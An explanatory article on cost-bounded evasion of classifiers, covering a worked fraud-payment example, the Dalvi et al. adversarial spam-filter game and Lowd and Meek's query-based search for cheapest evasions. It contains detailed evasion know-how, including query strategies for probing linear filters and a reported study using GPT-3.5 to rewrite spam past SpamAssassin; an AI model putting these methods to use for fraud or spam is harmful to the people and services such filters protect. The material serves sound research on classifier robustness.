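# Cost-Bounded Evasion Attacks: From Spam Filters to Modern Classifiers

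## What does it mean to put a cost on evading a classifier?

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to sort inputs into categories. Spam filters, malware scanners and card fraud checks are all classifiers. They work on features, which are recorded facts about an input, such as the words in an email or the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. Many classifiers combine the features into a single score and compare it with a threshold. If a payment scores above the threshold, the bank treats it as fraud and stops it.

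An evasion attack changes the input to a trained classifier to get a different label. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes it from poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. Its survey includes the real case of a New Jersey man who, according to federal prosecutors, wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past the face-recognition service ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Wigs cost very little compared with $2.5 million. Cost-based models of evasion make that comparison exact by setting what it takes to fool a classifier against what the attacker can spend or stands to earn.

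### One payment, eight versions

Suppose a fraud classifier gives a payment a score of 4.5, and the bank flags every payment that scores above 0. The fraudster can change three things. A new email domain costs $2 and lowers the score by 1, a new card type costs $20 and lowers it by 4, and a new device costs $50 and lowers it by 6. These are invented figures, but the three features are the ones that Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, let their attacker change in a data set of about 600,000 financial transactions. Three possible changes make eight versions of the payment:

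| Changes | Cost | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $0 | 4.5 | flagged |
| email | $2 | 3.5 | flagged |
| card | $20 | 0.5 | flagged |
| email and card | $22 | −0.5 | passes |
| device | $50 | −1.5 | passes |
| email and device | $52 | −2.5 | passes |
| card and device | $70 | −5.5 | passes |
| all three | $72 | −6.5 | passes |

The eight rows form the feasible set S(x), which contains every version of the input x that the attacker could produce. In this toy case every change is allowed, but real feasible sets exclude some. *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a malware file that no longer runs after being edited to evade a virus scanner.

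The second column is the adversarial cost, c(x, x′), which is what the attacker spends to turn x into x′. It can be measured in dollars, hours or any other unit of effort, and is zero if nothing changes. Here the costs of separate changes add up. This assumption is common and convenient, but it might not hold if a criminal marketplace sells a card and an email account as a bundle.

The cheapest row that passes is email plus card, at $22. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, named this quantity the minimal adversarial cost (MAC), which is the lowest cost among all inputs that the classifier labels as the attacker wants. The new device requires only one change, fewer than email plus card, but it costs $50.

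Now suppose the attacker has a budget, B, of $20. The best option within that budget is the new card, which lowers the score to 0.5, but the bank still flags the payment because the attacker is $2 short of what evasion costs. The result is the same whether the payment is worth $100 or $10,000, because the budget limits what the attacker can spend, regardless of what they would gain.

That second quantity is the gain, g. Take another attacker, with plenty of money, who would earn only $15 if this payment went through. The utility of an attack is the gain minus the cost, which for the cheapest evasion is $15 − $22 = −$7, so a rational attacker would not attempt it. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) already included this rule in its spam model, where the spammer alters a message only if the cheapest successful change costs less than the gain. Attackers may also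 require a minimum profit, a margin τ, in which case they attack only if g − c ≥ τ.

If the gain is the same for every version of the payment, this condition can be rearranged as c ≤ g − τ. Kireev and colleagues point out that this is again a budget, but each input now has its own. The calculation is more complicated if the disguise reduces the gain, as when a thief cuts a $2,000 transaction to $200 to look less suspicious. One way to handle this is to count the lost $1,800 as part of the cost. Lowd and Meek's cost function allows this, since they let it represent lost utility as well as expense, and they mention the card fraudster who forgoes certain purchases to avoid detection.

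### The other thing called "cost"

The same literature also uses "cost" for the harm that a wrong label causes whoever runs the classifier. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) collect these harms in a matrix, with one entry for each way of mistaking one class for another, because labeling a malicious program harmless does more damage than labeling a harmless one malicious. They assign no cost to the attacker's changes to an image, as long as no pixel value moves by more than a fixed amount.

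In the payment example, if the bank has to refund a $2,000 fraud, the wrong label costs the bank $2,000, but the adversarial cost is still $22. Dalvi and colleagues included both quantities in one model under separate symbols, and Kulynych and colleagues warn that their "cost" means the attacker's effort, not the harm considered in cost-sensitive work. "Cost" is still used for harm as well. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) also has a matrix of harms, in which a zero entry can mean that an attacker has no significant incentive to cause that particular mistake. Read that way, the matrix roughly indicates the attacker's gain, but it doesn't include the attacker's expenses.

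### Distances are costs with equal prices

Research on images mostly measures a change by its mathematical size, using an L_p norm. Write d_i for the change in feature i. The general formula is

‖d‖_p = (Σ |d_i|^p)^(1/p)

and four cases of it cover nearly all the work in the field (L_0 and L_∞ need definitions of their own):

- L_0 is the number of features that change.
- L_1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
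- L_2 is the straight-line distance.
- L_∞ is the largest single change.

If one feature rises by 3 and another falls by 4, the L_0, L_1, L_2 and L_∞ distances are 2, 7, 5 and 4, respectively. An L_p bound limits one of these distances to at most ε.

To see how this relates to cost, put a price w_i on each feature. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, study costs of the form

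c(x, x′) = (Σ w_i |x′_i − x_i|^p)^(1/p)

where a very expensive feature gets a large w_i, and one that the attacker must leave alone gets an infinite one. Set every w_i to 1 and the formula is the plain L_p distance. So an L_p distance is a cost function in which a unit of change has the same price in every feature. The payment example fits the formula too, with p = 1, prices of 2, 20 and 50, and each feature recorded as 1 if it changes and 0 if it doesn't.

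Without prices, the $22 evasion (email plus card) is no smaller than the $50 one (device alone) under any of the four norms. Email plus card measures 2 under L_0 and L_1, about 1.41 under L_2, and 1 under L_∞, while the device alone measures 1 under all four.

An L_p distance can serve as a cost function, but not every cost function can be written as an L_p distance. As Kireev and colleagues note, a cost function can assign a higher cost to raising a value than to lowering it. It can also set a separate cost for each swap between categories such as device types. An L_p distance is the same in both directions, so no choice of p will reproduce costs like these.

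### Four versions of the attacker's problem

The attacker's problem can take four forms. In each, x′ ranges over the feasible set, f is the score, and f(x′) ≤ 0 means that the payment passes. The loss ℓ is the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and for a fraudulent payment it grows as the score falls.

| Problem | Formula | The example payment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal cost | minimise c(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ 0 | email and card, $22 |
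| Cost-bounded | find any x′ with f(x′) ≤ 0 and c(x, x′) ≤ B | B = $20: nothing; B = $60: any of three versions |
| Utility-bounded | find any x′ with f(x′) ≤ 0 and g − c(x, x′) ≥ τ | g = $15, τ = 0: nothing; g = $60, τ = $20: email and card |
| L_p-bounded | maximise ℓ(f(x′), y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε, where y is the true label | L_0, ε = 1: device, $50; L_0, ε = 2: card and device, $70 |

The result in the last row is odd if cost means money. An attacker allowed two changes spends $70 on a card and a device, because that pair lowers the score the most, although $22 would have been enough to evade the classifier.

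Maximising a loss is still useful in practice, because a yes-or-no result gives a search algorithm little guidance. The bank flags the payment both before and after the attacker buys the new card, but the loss reflects the drop in score from 4.5 to 0.5, which is most of the way to passing. Kireev and colleagues therefore keep the loss and replace only the constraint, so their attacker maximises ℓ subject to c(x, x′) ≤ B. With two labels, maximising the loss is enough, because if any version within budget passes, the one with the lowest score passes too.

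### One curve, different tools

The first two problems look like different questions, one about the price of success and the other about success at a price. Over a whole set of inputs they carry the same information. Suppose the bank has stopped five frauds, with MACs of $3, $12, $22, $40 and $90. A perfect attacker with $20 to spend on each would get two of them through. With $22 it would be three, and with $50, four. In general,

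success rate at budget B = share of inputs with MAC(x) ≤ B.

An attack with budget B succeeds on an input exactly when the input's MAC, the cost of its lowest-cost evasion, is at most B. The success rate as a function of B is therefore the cumulative distribution of the MACs.

Image researchers draw this curve with ε on the horizontal axis, and often flip it to show the share of inputs that survive. The definition doesn't depend on L_p norms. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) states it for any distance function, and it still works if a cost replaces the distance. For the utility-bounded attacker, the definition needs a small change because each input has its own limit, g − τ. The payment that costs $90 to disguise may be well worth attacking if it carries $5,000, while the one that costs $12 is safe if it carries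 $10.

Real attacks may not find the cheapest evasion, so the cost they report is an upper bound on the MAC, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) stress for the L_p case in *Adversarial Frontiers*. A weak attack therefore makes a classifier look stronger than it is. If an attack tried only single changes to the example payment, it would find the $50 device change, and an evaluator would wrongly conclude that the payment was safe from anyone with $30.

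A single point on the curve can also mislead. Risse and colleagues compared image classifiers under L_∞ bounds, with ε in steps of 1/255, the spacing between neighbouring brightness levels. At one step, a classifier that had gone through adversarial training (training on inputs altered to fool it) made errors on 38% of images, against 43% for one trained with a different robust method. At eight steps, the adversarially trained classifier did worse, with errors on 92% of images against 73%. They also found that 12 of 22 papers on robustness from large conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one threshold. A bank that tested its fraud classifiers only at a budget of $20 could be misled in the same way.

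Although both problems give the same curve, the choice between them matters, partly because they can require different amounts of computation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks into fixed-budget and minimum-norm families, the L_p counterparts of the cost-bounded and minimal-cost problems. A minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest change, needs one run per input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains that sorting the resulting distances then gives the success rate at every threshold. A fixed-budget attack, used naively, has to run again for each new budget.

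An attacker with a budget can stop at the first evasion that fits it, while one who wants the lowest-cost evasion has to keep looking after succeeding. Stopping early saves time in practice but not in the worst case, because anyone who could always tell whether an evasion exists below a given budget B could find the MAC by binary search over budgets. Some minimum-norm attacks do something similar. The attack in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Roli and colleagues, 2021) looks for a confident wrong answer within the current ε and adjusts ε as it goes.

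The choice of problem matters more for defenders. Adversarial training requires a defined set of altered inputs that the classifier should get right, and a budget B defines that set as all feasible versions of an input that cost at most B. Training then searches for the worst of these versions and corrects the classifier on it. Kireev and colleagues say this is why they prefer the bounded form to the older search for minimal cost, since it lets them reuse the tools that image researchers built for L_p bounds.

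The drawback is that the defence's success now depends on B. If training raises the MAC of the example payment from $22 to $31, it fully protects that payment against an attacker with a $30 budget but does nothing against one with $40. Risse and colleagues saw what may be a trace of this in image classifiers trained against a fixed ε. On two standard data sets, the robustness curve bent at about the value of ε used in training, as if the method had moved inputs just past that limit and then stopped. A utility-bounded defence sets each payment's limit at g − τ, so a fraud that would earn the thief $5,000 gets far more protection in training than one that would earn $15.

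## How did the first model of spam filtering price the attacker's changes?

Early spam was easy to recognise because many messages had subject lines like "MAKE MONEY FAST!" that a filter could look for. *"In Vivo" Spam Filtering* (Fawcett, 2003) describes how filters and spammers then adapted to each other. Filters started to scan message bodies for words such as "viagra", and spammers switched to "v.ia.g.ra" or broke words up with HTML comments that the reader never saw. Some filters then removed the stray punctuation and treated it as further evidence of spam. By 2003 spammers were also padding their messages with ordinary English words, because they knew that many filters weighed every word statistically.

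Each round took the defenders time, since someone had to spot the new trick and rebuild the filter by hand. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues tried to automate part of that work. Learning methods for changing data already existed, but they assumed that the filter didn't affect how the data changed, whereas spammers change their messages to get past the filter. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the field of adversarial machine learning back to the paper by Dalvi and colleagues.

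### A game with two price lists

The model has two players, a classifier and an adversary. Emails are either spam or legitimate, and the adversary can alter only the spam. The classifier earns or loses a set amount for each kind of right or wrong answer. It also incurs a cost for each feature it measures. That cost is close to zero for email, but in counter-terrorism a single measurement might need staff and expensive equipment.

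W_i(x_i, x_i′) is the adversary's cost of changing feature i from x_i to x_i′, and the adversarial cost c(x, x′) is the sum of these costs. The gain g is what the adversary earns from a delivered spam minus what it earns from a blocked one.

Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one always exists in the special case where every change to a message costs either one unit or an infinite amount. Even then, finding it requires knowing the exact probability of every possible message.

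Finding an equilibrium is computationally infeasible in general. With n yes-or-no features there are 2^n possible messages, and a classifier assigns a label to each of them, so there are 2^(2^n) possible classifiers. Ten features already give 1,024 messages and about 10^308 classifiers, and the best general algorithms take time exponential in the number of classifiers. The equilibrium approach also assumes that the opponent plays perfectly. Real spammers don't, and standard game theory has no method for choosing a strategy against an imperfect opponent.

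So the paper studies one move at a time. The classifier first trains on mail the adversary hasn't altered, as if there were no adversary. The adversary then finds the best attack on that classifier, and the classifier computes the best reply.

### From words to log-odds

The classifier in the paper is naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the time. It counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. To judge a new message, it multiplies the frequencies of the message's features within each class, as if words occurred independently. Words don't occur independently ("mortgage" and "refinance" tend to appear together), but several studies had found the method surprisingly effective anyway, as Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000) point out in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*.

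Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Each feature contributes its log-odds,

LO(x_i) = ln [ P(x_i | spam) / P(x_i | legitimate) ]

The filter computes the log-odds that a message is spam by adding up a contribution from each word, plus the log of the overall ratio of spam to legitimate mail. A word that appears in 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail contributes ln 20, or about 3.0. A word that appears in 1% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail contributes about −2.3.

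The threshold depends on the penalties for mistakes. Suppose the classifier scores 1 for each right answer, −1 for a missed spam and −10 for a blocked legitimate message. Blocking a message instead of delivering it raises the score by 2 if the message is spam and lowers it by 11 if it is legitimate. The classifier should therefore block a message only if it is more than 11/2 = 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate. If the score for blocking a legitimate message is −1,000, the ratio rises to 500.5.

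The gap of a message is its log-odds minus the log of this ratio. The filter blocks the message if the gap is above zero, so the gap corresponds to the score f(x) in the payment example.

To get a message through, the adversary has to reduce the gap to zero. Adding the word that appears in 1% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail lowers the gap by about 2.4, because its absence contributes ln(0.99/0.90), about 0.1, and its presence contributes −2.3.

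### The cheapest disguise

The adversary now faces the minimal-cost problem, with each change closing part of the gap at a price:

minimise Σ W_i(x_i, x_i′) subject to Σ [LO(x_i) − LO(x_i′)] ≥ gap(x)

with at most one new value for each feature. Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the "minimum cost camouflage", and its cost is the MAC.

Suppose the gap is 3 and three changes are available. Change A closes the whole gap at a cost of 6, B closes 2 at a cost of 3, and C closes 1 at a cost of 1. B and C together also close the whole gap, at a total cost of 4.

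This is a form of the knapsack problem, in which a traveller with a weight limit picks the most valuable set of items to pack. The spammer has to reach a target rather than stay within a limit, but the difficulty is the same. Choosing the best value first doesn't always minimize the total cost. C is the best value, at a cost of 1 per unit of gap, followed by B at 1.5 and A at 2. If the gap were only 2, a spammer following that rule would choose C and then B at a total cost of 4, although B alone would close the gap at a cost of 3. Trying every combination always works, but 20 optional words make over a million combinations. The problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly.

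Dynamic programming gets around this by solving small versions of the problem first and reusing the answers. It rounds the log-odds gains to whole numbers, then fills in a table of F(i, w), the lowest cost of closing a gap of w with only the first i changes:

F(i, w) = min { F(i−1, w), F(i−1, w − gain_i) + cost_i }

The first option skips change i. The second makes change i, adds its cost, and leaves a smaller gap for the earlier changes to close. When the gap is zero or less, the cost is zero.

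| Changes available | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | impossible | impossible |
| C and B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C, B and A | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The 4 in the second row is the cost of making change B, which is 3 and leaves a gap of 1, plus the cost of closing that gap, which the row above lists as 1. In the last row, change A could close the whole gap at a cost of 6, but 4 is lower, so the entry stays at 4. The amount of computation grows with the size of the gap times the number of possible changes, rather than with the number of combinations. Finer rounding gives a more accurate answer but a bigger table.

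The stopping rule is the same as in the payment example. The adversary disguises the message only if the cheapest disguise costs less than g. Otherwise, the adversary sends it unchanged and the filter blocks it. A spammer who would earn 5 from the example message pays 4 to disguise it and keeps 1, while one who would earn 3 leaves it unchanged.

Sometimes the table is unnecessary. A spammer with a gap of 3 and a gain of 2 needs changes that close at least 1.5 of the gap per unit of cost. The best available change, C, closes only 1 per unit, so no combination of changes is worth making.

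### Which spam could this have been?

In the second half of the paper the classifier uses all this against the adversary. For each message x′ that arrives, it works out which spam the adversary could have turned into x′. Only one of the naive Bayes probabilities needs correcting, because the adversary leaves legitimate mail alone. Writing A(x) for what the adversary sends in place of x, the corrected probability is

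P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x with A(x) = x′

Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a certain message makes up 1 in 10,000 of both spam and legitimate mail. The odds that it is spam are even, below the 5.5 to 1 needed to block it, so the plain filter delivers it. Now suppose two blatant kinds of spam each make up 30 in 10,000 spam messages, and this message is the lowest-cost disguise for both. The adversary will send all of them in this form, so the message will account for 61 in 10,000 spam messages. The odds are now 61 to 1, and the filter should block it.

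Checking every possible original would take far too long, so Dalvi and colleagues narrow the search. A spammer who minimises cost makes no unnecessary changes, so undoing any one change must push the message back over the threshold. If a message scores 0.5 below the threshold, a word change that lowered the score by 2 could be part of a disguise, but one that lowered it by 0.3 could not, because the message would have passed without it. Dalvi and colleagues also proved that if x′ is the lowest-cost disguise for some spam, it is the lowest-cost disguise for every partly disguised version in between. The filter can therefore find all the suspicious words by undoing one change at a time. In the experiments, adding up the probabilities of the originals one change away worked well enough.

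The formula makes the new filter deliver some messages that the plain filter would block. If a spammer would have found such a message worth disguising, the model assumes that spam never arrives in the undisguised form, so the filter lets the message through. This rescues legitimate mail that looks a bit like spam, but it also lets in spam from anyone who doesn't disguise it.

### Results on two collections of email

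The first test collection, Ling-Spam, contains 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The second, Email-Data, has 642 legitimate emails about conferences and jobs and 789 spam messages. A delivered spam was worth 20 to the adversary, who could disguise messages in one of three ways:

- In the add-words scenario, each added word cost 1, so the adversary could afford about 20.
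- In the add-length scenario, each added character cost 0.1, which allowed about 200 characters.
- In the synonym scenario, the adversary paid 1 to replace a word with a synonym from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

The table gives results on Ling-Spam at three penalties for blocking a legitimate message. Each cell gives the number of missed spam messages, then the number of blocked legitimate ones.

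| Filter and attack | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no attack | 94 / 2 | 124 / 1 | 165 / 1 |
| Plain, added words | 481 / 2 | 481 / 1 | 481 / 1 |
| Adversary-aware, added words | 93 / 0 | 123 / 0 | 164 / 0 |
| Plain, added length | 477 / 2 | 477 / 1 | 477 / 1 |
| Adversary-aware, added length | 94 / 0 | 124 / 0 | 165 / 0 |
| Plain, synonyms | 408 / 2 | 413 / 1 | 414 / 1 |
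| Adversary-aware, synonyms | 164 / 1 | 196 / 0 | 229 / 0 |

With a penalty of 10, the plain filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when they were unaltered, and all 481 after the adversary added words. It was then worse than no filter, since it caught no spam and still blocked two legitimate messages. The adversary-aware filter missed 93, which reversed almost all of the attack's effect. When the adversary used synonyms instead, it had fewer ways to change a message, and fewer disguised messages got past the plain filter, but the adversary-aware filter also recovered less of the loss.

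The number of blocked legitimate messages fell from two to none, as the formula predicts, but the drop is too small to prove much by itself.

The result for added words depends heavily on spammers behaving as modeled. The plain filter caught 387 of the 481 spam messages when they were unaltered. The attack got all 481 through, so each of those 387 must have been possible to disguise at a cost the model allowed. If the spammers had sent the 387 messages unaltered, the adversary-aware filter would have delivered all of them, according to its formula.

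Ling-Spam's legitimate messages are also more specialised than most people's email, as Androutsopoulos and colleagues, who built it, acknowledge. This probably makes the added-words attack look more effective than it would be in an ordinary inbox, where few words would signal a legitimate message as strongly as some linguistics terms do in Ling-Spam. As a partial check, Dalvi and colleagues trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on Email-Data. The results were only slightly worse than when they trained the filters on Email-Data.

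### A game that never settles

Real spammers would respond to the new filter, so the paper also ran the game for over a dozen rounds on Ling-Spam, with the adversary adding words to its spam. In each round, the adversary trained a naive Bayes copy of the latest filter on that filter's decisions and attacked the copy. The filter then adapted to the new attack. The adversary-aware filter did much better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's average utility kept switching between two values.

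Spammers in this scenario could only add words, so they cycled through the same vocabulary. Suppose "meeting" is a strong sign of legitimate mail. Spammers add it to everything, so the next filter learns to associate it with spam, and the spammers drop it. It then becomes a sign of legitimate mail again, and they go back to using it.

The adversary in this experiment always treated the filter as naive Bayes, even after the filter had become more complicated. Dalvi and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the naive Bayes copies performed about as well as the real filter. They left open when such a game would converge. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) describes the equilibrium of a related game in which the defender is unsure of the attacker's payoff.

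### What each side has to know

The attack requires the filter's word probabilities, and the defence requires the spammer's gain and the cost of each change. The model assumes that each side has this information about the other. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that this was unlikely in practice, but thought each side could usually make a rough guess. A year later, Lowd and Meek called the attacker's perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied attackers who have to learn about a filter by sending it queries.

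Evidence from the time suggests that ignorance did hold spammers back. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, quotes the programmer Paul Graham's argument that the most innocent words in anyone's mail are their friends' names and the terms they use at work, which a spammer can't know. When Graham-Cumming added random words to a short spam and tested it on his own filter, 0.04% of the modified messages got through. He found a small set of words that worked, but only after sending one user 10,000 messages containing a hidden image that showed which ones had arrived.

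Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, had more success with common English words. When they added 100 of these words to a short spam message, the filter SpamBayes let through 943 of 1,000 versions. CRM114, another filter, let none through, even with 400 added words. The messages had few headers (the lines that record sender and route). Real filters also use headers, so the test may overstate the attack's strength. Even so, the attack needed far more than the 20 words that were enough for an adversary who knew the filter's probabilities.

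The assumption about what the defender knows is just as doubtful. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) object that attackers try to hide exactly the information the filter needs. They add that later game-theoretic models mostly still assumed the defender had it.

Two years earlier, *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) introduced a filter that accounts for uncertainty about the spammer. It treats the spammer's gain, costs and expected chance of being caught as random quantities and simulates many possible spammers. The share of them who would turn x into x′ becomes the weight of x in the sum, where the original formula allows only 0 or 1. A message that most spammers would disguise can therefore keep a small weight instead of dropping out of the sum.

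The comparison of the two approaches used 4,601 emails and spammers who could add at most one word. When the spammers' estimates of their chance of being caught roughly matched the filters' assumptions, the two approaches did about equally well, and a filter that assumed too much uncertainty did worse. As the spammers' estimates moved further from those assumptions, the filter that allowed for uncertainty began to outperform the other, and its accuracy stayed above 87% throughout.

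But the test varied only that one judgement. Both filters still used roughly the right costs for the spammer's changes, and both were built for the attack they faced, an added word. The 2004 experiments have the same weakness, because each adversary-aware filter faced the attack it was built for. Neither paper reports how a filter built for added words performs when the spammer uses synonyms instead.

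The model's costs were placeholders too. Charging one unit per word is convenient, but padding and rewording take real spammers very different amounts of work. Graham (2003) observed in *So Far, So Good* that software could add random words or misspell the incriminating ones, but that neither trick worked well. His filter gave "V1agra" a higher spam probability (0.9998) than "Viagra" (0.9848). He thought that only rewriting the message in less spammy language was likely to succeed. Spammers would have to do that laborious rewriting themselves, because, he wrote, "It would take AI to do that" with software.

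Attackers could save effort by swapping synonyms automatically. Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues (2007), in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, tried this with WordNet on 100 spam messages. In the most aggressive version, which also disguised some letters, the number that got through rose from 25 to 32 for the filter SpamAssassin, from 25 to 56 for DSPAM and from 15 to 23 for Gmail. SpamAssassin held up better than DSPAM largely because it also checked links, which synonym swaps don't change, against lists of known spam sites.

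Language models have since made full rewriting cheap. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, rephrase spam that SpamAssassin had caught, which cost about 0.17 cents per message. With most headers removed, 73.7% of the rewritten messages passed, although there were only 137 of them. With the original headers in place, 9.4% passed. Replacing single suspicious words from a list got at most 0.4% through. The spam was almost 20 years old, and the model refused about a fifth of the requests. *Constructing and Benchmarking* (2025) also cites a study in which rephrasing by language models substantially lowered detection by Gmail and by the commercial filter Proofpoint.

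A flat price of 0.17 cents per rewrite doesn't fit a model in which each changed word adds to the cost. A spammer can also send one rewritten message to thousands of people, so the cost per recipient is close to zero. At prices that low, the stopping rule rarely applies, and the adversary-aware filter would have to assume that spammers disguise every message they can.

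## Can an attacker find the cheapest evasion without knowing the classifier?

A spammer who doesn't know a filter's word probabilities can open an account with the same email provider, send test messages (queries) to it and see which reach the inbox. In 2005 Lowd and Meek asked how many queries an attacker needs to find the cheapest evasion, or one that costs only a little more. For linear classifiers, which include naive Bayes, they found methods that need few enough queries to be a realistic threat.

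### The rules of the search

The attacker starts with a cost function, an input that the classifier flags, and an input that it lets through. For a spammer, these inputs could be a blocked spam email and an ordinary email. The attacker knows which features the classifier uses and can query the classifier with any combination of them, but sees only the label, not the score.

The target is the MAC, or in symbols:

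MAC(x) = min c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) ≤ 0

Lowd and Meek call an input that achieves this minimum an instance of minimal adversarial cost, or IMAC. Finding one exactly may take too many queries, so they also define a looser target, the set of evasions that cost at most k times the minimum:

k-IMAC(x) = { x′ : f(x′) ≤ 0 and c(x, x′) ≤ k · MAC(x) }

In the payment example, the MAC is $22. With k = 2, the limit is $44, and only the combination of a new email and a new card qualifies. With k = 2.5, the limit rises to $55, so a new device ($50) and a new device with a new email ($52) also qualify.

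The learning problem is called adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE). A family of classifiers is ACRE learnable under a family of cost functions if some algorithm always finds an IMAC with polynomially many queries. It is ACRE k-learnable if some algorithm always finds a member of the k-IMAC set within the same limit. "Polynomially many" means that the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the number of digits needed to write out the classifier and the two starting inputs. With n = 100 features, a method that needs n² queries takes 10,000, while one that needs 2^n takes about 10^30.

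The definition counts only queries to the classifier. It does not limit other computation, so an attacker who has learned enough may go through every possible input offline.

For some classifiers, no attacker of this kind can reliably find the lowest-cost evasion in a practical number of queries. For example, a classifier with yes-or-no features might let through exactly two inputs, and the attacker might start with the higher-cost one. Every query except the correct guess then returns "flagged" and rules out only one candidate, so finding the lower-cost input can take exponentially many queries. But if all inputs cost the same, the attacker needs no queries, because the passing input they already have is as good as any other. The difficulty of evasion therefore depends on the combination of classifier and cost function.

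Lowd and Meek concentrate on linear cost functions, which are the weighted L_p costs with p = 1:

c(x, x′) = Σ w_i |x′_i − x_i|

Here x is the input the attacker most wants to use, such as the spam with the best sales pitch, and w_i is again the cost of changing feature i. Removing the product's name from an advertisement should cost more than removing most other words. In the uniform version, every feature has a cost of 1.

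### With continuous features, one is enough

A linear classifier multiplies each feature x_i by a weight v_i, adds up the results and flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold T. Its score is f(x) = Σ v_i x_i − T, so it flags inputs with positive scores. Suppose a flagged payment has a score of 6, and the attacker can adjust two continuous features. Each unit of feature A lowers the score by 2 and costs $4, while each unit of feature B lowers it by 3 and costs $9. Lowering the score to 0 takes three units of A, for $12, or two units of B, for $18. A mixture falls in between, such as one unit of B and one and a half of A for $15.

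The cheapest evasion changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. This works because the attacker can change that feature by exactly the amount needed to evade the classifier. In the 2004 spam model, each change was all or nothing, so starting with the change that moved the score most for its cost could fail.

What remains is to find out which feature that is. The attacker can't see the weights, but can measure them against each other:

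1. Start from the flagged input and change its features one at a time to match the passing input. At some point the label flips, and the feature that flipped it must have a weight other than zero. This takes at most one query per feature.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the input sits almost exactly on the boundary, then move it one unit into the passing side. The input is now a known distance from the boundary, with the first feature's weight as the unit.
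3. From there, move each other feature until the label flips, doubling the step until it does and then halving to find the exact point. A feature that flips the label after a short move has a large weight.
4. Divide each weight by its price and pick the highest ratio. Go back to the original input and move that one feature until the input passes.

If A is the first feature in the example, changing B by two-thirds of a unit flips the label, so B's weight is 1.5 times A's. Dividing each weight by the feature's cost gives 1/4 for A and 1.5/9, or 1/6, for B, so the attacker chooses A.

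Changing a feature with zero weight never flips the label, so the attacker has to know when to stop trying. The attacker can work this out from the cost of changing each feature. If a feature's weight is tiny compared with the spread of these costs, its weight-to-cost ratio can't be the highest, and the attacker can treat the weight as zero.

Lowd and Meek prove that this procedure finds an evasion within a factor of 1 + ε of the MAC, for any ε above zero. (In this section ε is the error in the cost, not the radius of an L_p bound.) Halving the error takes only roughly one more query per feature.

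In the proof, a feature can take any value, however extreme. Real features have limits, so a fraudster who benefits from an older account can't claim one that is 300 years old. The attacker would have to change the best feature as far as possible, then move on to the next best.

### With words, swap two changes for one

A word is either in a message or not, so a spammer can't push one word further and further. Lowd and Meek's method for such yes-or-no features assumes that every change costs the same. It begins with the legitimate email and works back towards the spam. The legitimate email passes the filter, but it might differ from the spam in 300 words, which makes it a very expensive disguise and a useless advertisement. The attacker then tries two kinds of edit:

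- Undo one of the changes, and keep the edit if the message still passes.
- Replace two of the changes with a single different one, and again keep the edit if the message still passes.

Every successful edit lowers the cost by one. The search ends when no edit of either kind gets through.

The search can end too early. Suppose the spam has a gap of 10 to close, and the attacker has reached a message with three changes that close 4, 3 and 3. Two other changes that close 5 each would together be enough. Undoing any of the three leaves the message blocked. Swapping the two 3s for a 5 gives 4 + 5 = 9, still short, and swapping the 4 and a 3 for a 5 gives only 8. The search therefore stops at a cost of 3, although the MAC is 2.

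But the search can't end at more than twice the MAC. Suppose the MAC is still 2 and the attacker has a message with five changes. The two changes in the best disguise together close at least 10, so the better one closes at least 5. None of the attacker's five changes can be undone with the message still passing, so any four of them close less than 10. If those four are split into two pairs, at least one pair closes less than 5. Replacing that pair with the change that closes at least 5 gives a message that still passes with four changes instead of five, so the search was not over. The full proof sets aside any changes the two messages share and compares the rest.

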